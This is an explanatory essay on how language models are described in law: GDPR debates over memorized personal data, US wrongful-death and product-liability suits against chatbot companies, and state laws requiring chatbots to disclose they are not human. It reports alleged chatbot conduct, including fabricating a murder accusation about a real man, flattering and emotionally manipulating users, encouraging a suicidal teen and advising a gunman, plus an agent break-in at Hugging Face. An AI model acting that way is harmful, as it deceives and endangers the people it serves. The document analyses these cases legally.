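Europeans have another option besides suing for defamation when a chatbot says something false about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets them ask a company what personal data it holds about them, require it to correct mistakes and, in some circumstances, make it erase the data. They don't need to show that the falsehood harmed them. But these rights cover only personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a language model contains no such information, nobody can use these rights to demand a correction to it.

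In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, the regulator for the German city-state, concluded that language models contain no personal data. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) is a non-binding discussion paper meant to guide companies and public authorities. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial.

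### From tokens to "no personal data"

The commissioner's argument concerns only the language model, not the chatbot built around it, which also has an interface, filters and sometimes a database or web search. Split into tokens, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these fragments contains information about Mia Müller, and "gel" can also begin "gelb", the German for yellow.

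Training then leaves only numbers that reflect how tokens relate to each other. For example, in some contexts "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The commissioner regards this as a fact about the language, not about a woman called Müller. The model does not store her name as text or contain an entry to look up. The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a model's training data the way the right key completely restores an encrypted text.

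The legal part of the argument relies on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The commissioner argues that each of these points to a particular person or to something that person owns, and that tokens and the numbers that connect them lack this "direct, targeted association".

The commissioner still had to address attacks that make models repeat their training text. Under the court's case law, a person counts as identifiable only if someone could identify them legally and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner thinks such attacks probably fail this test, since they require expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results, and may break German criminal law. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200. The commissioner replied that the $200 covered only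 25 million queries, not the researchers' skill or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

### What someone could still demand

Suppose a city's chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she owes back taxes. On the commissioner's view, she can ask the city what the chatbot's inputs and outputs contain about her, and have the city correct them or, where the GDPR provides for it, erase them. She can't ask anyone to correct the model, and the GDPR's accuracy requirement for personal data doesn't apply to it. The city could presumably satisfy her request with a filter that blocks the false claim.

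If the developer broke the law by training the model on her data, the developer is answerable, but the city may keep using the model. The city may also store a copy on its own server without data protection law applying to that copy. This matters most for models that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. A correction by one operator does not change the other copies, so she would have to find each operator and ask again.

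Under the commissioner's view, companies still need a legal basis to train on personal data, and chatbot operators remain responsible for what users see. The commissioner also advises operators to add filters against extraction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model contains no personal data to extract.

Jess Miers, in her 2023 defence of ChatGPT under American law, argued that its output consists entirely of other people's material. The Hamburg commissioner argues nearly the opposite, that a model newly creates everything it produces. Both start from an account of next-token prediction and reach conclusions that reduce a company's responsibility, but next-token prediction can't establish both descriptions of the output.

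### Memorized text

The account of tokens is accurate, but it stops too early. The likelihood of "ller" after "Mü" is indeed a fact about German. But a language model takes account of all the preceding tokens, and what it predicts after "Mia Müller was born on" may depend on what its training text said about Mia Müller. The probability of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

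$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If training has raised the probability of each token in a 100-token passage to 0.99, and the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the passage comes out word for word about 37 times in 100. If the software always takes the most likely token, the passage comes out every time. At a probability of 0.5 per token, random drawing would produce it less than once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. So a model can reliably reproduce a passage that isn't stored as text anywhere inside it, which researchers call memorization.

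The Hamburg commissioner points out that a model's output can match its training text by coincidence. Coincidence could explain a correct guess at someone's home town, but not a long matching passage. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

A court made a more specific finding that November, though in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". *German court rules ChatGPT violated copyright over song lyrics* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued its models do not store or copy individual works, which is close to the Hamburg argument. The court disagreed. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich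 I)* says the judges were convinced that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, and ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found the lyrics were reproduced twice, once in the model and again when the chatbot gave them to a user.

Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics. It also reports that the court held OpenAI responsible instead of the users because the company had chosen the training data and designed the models.

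The Munich ruling is about whether a work was copied, so it doesn't decide whether information relates to a person, which is the GDPR's test for personal data. The judges also dismissed a claim much closer to data protection, which Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes as a violation of personality rights through the false attribution of altered lyrics. Famous lyrics are easier to memorize than a private person's address, because the lyrics appear on many websites and the address may appear on only one. An appeal is also pending. But the case undermines the step from "the model keeps only numbers" to "the model can't contain this particular text", and the Hamburg conclusion depends on that step.

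It is also doubtful whether it matters that a model has no record to look up. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint from someone in the Netherlands who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data had no index like a search engine's. It said it could search for an e-mail address, and had found no match for the complainant's, but couldn't find every passage about a given person. Even the Hamburg commissioner agrees that training text can contain personal data. If it can do so without an index, a model's lack of one doesn't show that the model contains none.

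So I think the commissioner's description of the mechanism is mostly right and does not support the legal conclusion.

It may well be impossible to recover anything about most of the people in a particular model's training text. But that depends on the model and the person, so it has to be tested.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered the question at Ireland's request. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024, it concluded that one can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The board added that information extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model has inferred it statistically.

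A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. A public model may therefore need more resistance to attack than one that only a company's employees can use. The developer has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous, such as results of tests against known attacks, and a regulator can treat inadequate evidence as a breach in itself.

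The Hamburg commissioner had also asked how much effort it takes to extract data, but gave one answer for all language models. Other German and Swiss commentators had already been more cautious. The law firm VISCHER argued in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that whether a model holds personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. In October 2024 the regulator of another German state, Baden-Württemberg, noted that people may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

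The two views have different consequences when a developer had no legal basis for using personal data in training:

| Situation | Hamburg commissioner | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model itself | The breach does not make using the model unlawful | Regulators decide case by case, and can order the developer to erase the data or, if proportionate, the model |
| Another company deploys the model | That company isn't answerable for the breach | That company should have checked how the developer trained the model, and can't ignore a regulator's or court's finding |
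| The model is demonstrably anonymous | The commissioner puts all language models in roughly this position | The breach should not affect later use of the model |

The board's position is stricter on developers, but it leaves much to each regulator's judgment. Retraining a large model to remove one person's data would be expensive, and the board lets regulators weigh feasibility against the risk to that person. Someone who complains about a single false sentence might get a filter rather than a retrained model under either view.

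### What OpenAI said it could not correct

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that directly raise the question of whether language models hold personal data. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts. noyb objects that blocking leaves the false information in the system.

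The false date may not have been stored in the system. A model that lacks someone's birthday may produce a plausible one when asked, and then there is no stored mistake to correct. Developers could still train the model to give the right date or decline to answer. Under the Hamburg view, they would not have to do either, as long as the chatbot stopped showing users the wrong date.

The second complaint concerns a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but ChatGPT had his home town and the number of his sons right. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) says that OpenAI sent him a template reply. It asks Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggests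 a fine.

By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Under the Hamburg regulator's view, these changes gave him much of what he could claim. noyb answers that the false data may still be in the model, and that he can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. Nobody has shown that the data is still there, but Holmen has no way to check.

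noyb's complaint also relies on next-token prediction. It quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model predicts the next most likely word, along with OpenAI's warning that the "probabilistic nature of machine learning" can make output inaccurate. noyb treats this as an admission that the product can't meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement. This is a form of the accountability argument, and it starts from the same facts that led the Hamburg commissioner to exempt the model from that requirement.

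Neither complaint has produced a decision. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Austria's regulator concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the first case alone, and that the Irish regulator passed the case to a complaints unit in January 2025. It was still pending this October. The Irish regulator now leads the second case as well, and noyb has logged no progress in it since June 2025. People with serious complaints have waited a long time, but the logs record disputes over jurisdiction and access to documents, and no ruling that a model can't hold personal data. The Hamburg view could still affect the outcome, but there is no sign that it caused the delay.

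### The proposed change to the definition

Lawmakers could change whether a language model counts as holding personal data by redefining the term. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus for data rules, separate from the one that postponed parts of the AI Act. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that under the data proposal, data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. That might have helped companies that deploy a model but cannot practically extract data from it. It would probably have helped developers less, because they can compare the model's output with the training text.

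The EU's data protection bodies objected. According to IAPP, they wanted the definition of personal data to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states would add wording on when a person is identifiable, which could matter for language models. They also backed an exception, with safeguards, that would let companies use sensitive personal data to develop and operate AI.

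The European Parliament still has to agree a position before negotiations can start, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy. The current definition applies until Parliament and the member states agree. Ireland's minister for European affairs defended the member states' plan as a way to cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive. People who think highly of language models could equally make this argument for lighter rules.

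## Wrongful-death and injury suits: is a chatbot a product, a speaker or a tool?

Since 2024, families in the United States who blame a chatbot for a death have sued chatbot companies under product liability law, which people also use against the makers of faulty cars. The companies reply that a chatbot isn't a product, because it gives people speech or information. Both sides therefore have to tell the court what a language model is, and their descriptions change with the legal question.

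### What a product claim requires

Under strict product liability, injured people have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because of its design or because the company failed to warn of a danger.

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case over the death of a 16-year-old, relies on this test in arguing that ChatGPT was unsafe, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Under the second, courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, usually by asking whether the company could have built something safer.

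Suppose someone tells the court that a chatbot "only predicts text". The remark affects each part of the claim differently:

| What the plaintiff must show | What the remark suggests | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is a product | Software computed the words and nobody meant them, so they look less like an author's ideas | Plaintiff |
| Its design was defective | Users should expect little from it, and it may be too crude to recognise someone in danger | Company |
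| The company failed to warn | Users already know what they are dealing with | Company |
| The defect caused the injury | Predicted text is a weak influence beside a person's own troubles and choices | Company |

A plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to play down the model's abilities while the court decides whether product law applies, and to stop once the court has decided. The company has the opposite incentives.

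A plaintiff can avoid the question of what counts as a product by suing for negligence, which means showing that the company didn't take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm. In *K.G.M.*, a California case about social media, the plaintiffs won on negligence even though the court had ruled that the platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Other California courts have disagreed about whether platforms are products. The classification matters because strict liability, which applies to products, is easier to prove than negligence, but losing that argument doesn't necessarily end a case.

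### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology and hired the founders back. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), she claimed the defendants marketed the app as an AI that feels alive and can hear, understand and remember its users. The app displayed a small warning that everything its characters said was made up, but she considered the warning ineffective.

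Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. It argued partly that software isn't a tangible good and so can't be the subject of a strict liability claim, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. But it relied mostly on the First Amendment. According to Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company argued that the characters produce "pure speech" and that users have a right to receive it whatever its source. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that the amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers."

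Garcia answered that the app's outputs were "probabilistic computations" and that, like a parrot, it generated predicted responses without understanding them. Her lawyers called the models "machines without sentience or cognition" and said that speech requires someone who intends to convey a message. They also cited a 1980s case in which a federal appeals court refused to hear a claim about the free-speech rights of Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech. Character Technologies pointed out that the court had dealt with the claim in a humorous footnote that didn't discuss the rights of listeners.

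Three youth organisations supported Garcia. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* summarises their brief, which argued that language models generate text "through statistical methods applied to training data" and have no expressive purpose. One of the three, Encode, had a year earlier co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. People who describe a model in deflating terms in court may still take its dangers very seriously.

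A chatbot's lack of intentions doesn't settle whether its output is protected speech. Video games have no intentions either, but US courts protect them because the people who make them are expressing something. Eric Goldman adds in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot itself. The defendants were companies, which do have rights. Garcia had a better argument, which was that a chatbot differs from a scripted game because nobody at Character Technologies had chosen the words her son read or could have predicted them.

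Goldman notes that the company defended its users' right to listen without saying who was speaking, perhaps so that it could still deny being a publisher if somebody sued it for defamation. It therefore had no clear answer when Garcia argued that nobody was speaking.

### The May 2025 order and the settlement

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. In her order, quoted by Courthouse News, she faulted the companies for not explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. But she did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center. Her decision left open whether the output was speech, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called it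 a "punt".

Critics thought even that went too far. Goldman considers stringing words together the literal definition of speech, so in his view a court can only ask whose speech it is. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues the ruling "misses the mark".

Conway also held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she connected them to the conversations by reasoning that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

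A missing age check is a defect however well the language model works, so this part of the order didn't need to play down what the model is. Other complaints are harder to classify. Garcia objected that the characters spoke in the first person to seem real, which is a design choice that users experience only as words. Goldman thinks the distinction between design and words is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. I think it works for age checks but not for a character's personality, which is where much of the alleged harm came from.

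The deflating claim that a language model means nothing by its words helped to keep Google in the case, as one would expect from the accountability argument. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google had decided not to launch the technology, and that its employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". According to the rest of the warning, people who read fluent text in their own language assume that somebody meant it and is accountable for it. That part repeats a passage from "Stochastic Parrots", two of whose authors had led Google's AI ethics team. Conway ruled that this allegation could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Google could still have tried to show that the developers had since dealt with the concern.

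Downplaying the model probably helped Garcia on the speech question too. Goldman mentions *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game Roblox was addictive, partly because its interactive features were protected expression. If Conway had treated Character.AI like a game, Garcia might have lost most of her case, though she had other arguments ready, including that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that furthers harmful conduct.

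No higher court reviewed the case. The free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), calling AI "an integral and pervasive tool for communication". The attempt failed in July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app had caused her son's death.

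### How a program without a mind can manipulate people

Garcia called the chatbot a parrot that understood nothing, and said it had manipulated her son for hours and pushed him towards suicide. These claims are compatible, because a machine can influence people without understanding them. People confided even in ELIZA, which understood nothing, and slot machines keep people playing because their designers studied how to do so.

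Her claims about control are harder to reconcile. To show that the output wasn't human speech, Garcia described an "unpredictable, non-determinative system" whose workings people can't fully examine, "let alone control". But to show negligence, she said that the defendants knew or should have known what their chatbot would do, and that they could have programmed it not to abuse children. The best reply is that a company can foresee a kind of output without foreseeing any particular sentence, just as a brewery knows that some customers will crash their cars without knowing which ones. Conway accepted, at least provisionally, that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

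Lawyers who accuse a company of deliberate manipulation face a further difficulty. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the families, said in October 2026 that OpenAI's models "are designed to manipulate users' emotions" (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If the developer's purposes shape every reply, it is easier to argue that the replies express something on the developer's behalf. Jess Miers now describes chatbots in similar terms, as expressive systems that reflect their developers' intentions. But a company can want people to keep typing without having any message for them, and many design choices are like this. That objection would be weaker against a company that had trained its model to promote a political view.

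Plaintiffs also don't need a low opinion of AI to bring these suits. Tech Justice Law's newest clients include the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15 after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His father said that AI would help to cure cancer, but that none of this happens "in a chat with a fifteen-year-old".

### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), systematically isolated him from the people he loved. They also allege, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but that the company put longer sessions ahead of his safety and didn't end the conversations.

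In its November filing, described by Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death. As evidence, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI did not argue that ChatGPT was too simple to have such an effect.

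The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it was improving ChatGPT's training "to recognize and respond to signs of mental or emotional distress", which few people would expect of autocomplete. The two sides largely agree that the software can recognise a user in trouble, but they disagree about what it did next and whether that made a difference.

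Both sides can use the 100 referrals. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, which helps OpenAI argue that its design was reasonable. They also suggest that the software had detected the danger, so a design that ended the conversation or alerted somebody may have been feasible. The family would have had less evidence for this if the program had been crude.

OpenAI did play down its product in one part of its defence, which relied on its terms of use. Users agree under those terms not to treat the output as "a sole source of truth", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss. The clause resembles the disclaimer that helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but it fits this case badly. A warning about factual errors, such as a wrong date or an invented lawsuit, doesn't prepare users for a chatbot that is patient,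 always available and good at sounding as if it cares. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

No court has ruled on these arguments at trial. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. By August, the court had got as far as approving a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

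### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information relevant to the attack. She claims that the chatbot advised the gunman on how to carry out the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

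In its September motion to dismiss, OpenAI says it could not have known what the FSU shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It went further in a motion against three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

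OpenAI's defence treats ChatGPT as a tool for looking things up, like a street map. Nobody sues a map's publisher because a burglar used it, however good the map is, so OpenAI can make this defence without saying that its model is weak. The defence is strongest when the answers were accurate and available elsewhere. It is weaker if the chatbot did something a map can't, such as responding to signs of a plan by encouraging it, which is what the plaintiffs allege.

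In *Walters*, OpenAI suggested that probabilistic outputs can never really count as fact, whereas in the later Florida case it described its output as factual information. Either description could be right about a particular answer, since a model can invent an embezzlement and correctly report a building's opening hours. But neither is a settled account of what ChatGPT is, and OpenAI used each where it would defeat the claim before the court.

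The argument that OpenAI could not have known depends on whose knowledge counts. Presumably no employee read the gunman's conversations as they happened. If a court sees ChatGPT as a program that continues text, it has little reason to find that anyone knew of the danger. If the software can recognise a dangerous conversation, a plaintiff can argue that the company should have set it up to alert someone. Judge Seeborg rejected a similar plea of ignorance from Meta over scam advertisements. On this question the plaintiffs want the court to take the model's abilities seriously, and calling it "just autocomplete" would help OpenAI, as the underregulation argument predicts. OpenAI's reported arguments don't include that description, perhaps because it would be hard to reconcile with what the company says about its safeguards.

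The widow replied in October that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. By speaking of conduct, she shifted attention from the chatbot's words to the company's decisions, much as Conway had separated an app's design from its ideas. That separation is harder to make here because Garcia could point to missing age checks, while the widow's complaint is largely about what ChatGPT told an adult.

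### What the states pleaded

Eight states could avoid most of these questions because they sued over what OpenAI had said about its product. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, but the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Seven of the attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's, Kris Mayes, is a Democrat. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents.

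The complaints cover harms from both error and competence. The states cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". They also say that some models flatter users and mimic human emotion, and treat this as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. On agents that commit computer crimes, they cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued separately over that break-in in November. Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

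A deception claim depends on the difference between what a company said and what it sold. The states therefore rely on hype in OpenAI's marketing, and they don't have to decide whether the model is weak or powerful. If OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as glorified autocomplete that often gets things wrong, the states would have had a weaker case about reliability, but they could still have claimed that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

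Florida had sued in June, and its Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for what the complaint calls "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from third parties. The state would not ask for this if it thought the software was trivial. None of the allegations in these lawsuits has been proved, but officials are using the same suits to act on present harms and on fears about more capable systems. That is some evidence against the argument that worrying about future systems distracts from present harms.

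### Europe's answer to the product question

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, includes software in its definition of a product, so OpenAI could not argue there that software isn't one. The preamble makes clear that the definition covers AI systems, including those used online. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985.

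An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely. This could matter a good deal for language models, because even their developers can't fully explain particular outputs.

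The directive also limits two of the defences OpenAI has used in America. A company can't exclude its liability through its terms of use, and it remains fully liable to the victim if a defect and another person's act together caused the damage. The victim's own fault can still reduce what the company owes.

The preamble says, however, that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Someone hurt by the same advice from a chatbot could argue that the software was defective, and the company could answer that only the information was wrong.

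## Laws that make chatbots say they are not human

Lawsuits can begin only after someone gets hurt. American states have also tried to prevent the harm, often by requiring companies to remind users that a chatbot isn't a person. These laws make companies play down their own products, but the required message is narrower than "just autocomplete" because it doesn't address how well a chatbot can comfort, persuade or flatter.

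### What New York and California require

New York's law on companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant, took effect in November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship. To meet this definition, the system must remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions that go beyond what the user raised, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

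Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. It must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues, but it need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* bans AI companions that lack a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Users can't sue under the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

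The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) ties notice more strictly to mistaken identity, requiring operators to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. An operator could argue that it owes no notice to an adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion, because that person is hardly misled.

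If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. For users of any age, it must have and publish a crisis protocol. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

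If a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for seven hours without stopping, a New York operator has to give the notice at the start, after three hours and after six. A California operator that knows the user's age has to disclose that the companion is an AI and then give reminders on the same schedule. An adult who talks for two hours every evening gets one notice a day in New York and perhaps none in California. Someone whose attachment builds over months of such shorter conversations never gets the three-hour reminder.

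New York's first law also leaves out systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A company that sells a general assistant as a work tool could try to use this exclusion even if lonely customers confide in the assistant. As with Europe's exemption for minor tasks, the company gains by playing down the product's role. California's exclusion is harder to use because it covers bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

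### How other states changed the reminder

By September 2026, ten more states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Hawaii's is in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 15 states because it includes other chatbot laws, such as those on mental health bots. Democrats had introduced 53% of the bills and Republicans 46%, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). More laws may follow, as Pennsylvania's House passed a children's chatbot safety bill in September, although a senior Republican complained that it was invasive (*House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026).

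All twelve states with companion laws require some disclosure that the user is talking to AI. They differ on how often operators must repeat a reminder:

| Repeated reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for all users, and hourly for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
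| Hourly for minors only | Hawaii |

Oregon's repeated message tells minors to take a break. Washington also requires operators to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", so they can apply to products not sold as companions.

All twelve laws also require a crisis protocol. In Oregon, an operator must use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot responds when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Ten of the states add duties towards minors, such as limiting rewards for staying in the conversation or ensuring the chatbot doesn't discourage a child from asking an adult for help.

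Connecticut goes further and bans companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A company can't satisfy that rule by telling children that the bot is only software.

### Do users mistake what they are talking to?

The reminder is based on the theory that users come to harm because they misunderstand what they are talking to. Lawmakers want to ensure that people "are not deceived or misled about the limitations of the interaction", according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. The theory makes sense for a bot that poses as a person on a dating site, because the deception ends once the user knows it is a bot. It is less convincing for someone who chose an AI companion and already knows it is not human.

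In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, objected to requiring chatbots to say they are not human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius thinks it would be a mistake to expect these reminders to give much protection to people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". The two researchers also argue that reminders could make things worse, because someone who turns to a chatbot for lack of anyone else may feel more alone each time it says it is not human.

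Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect the danger to depend on the conversation, so a reminder during a chat about recipes might be harmless. In another UW-Milwaukee release, Campos-Castillo mentions a young person whose final message before dying by suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. That suggests a user can understand that a chatbot belongs to a different world and still be in great danger. It doesn't show that a reminder caused the death, and legislators can't learn from one case how often reminders backfire. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abolish reminders. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

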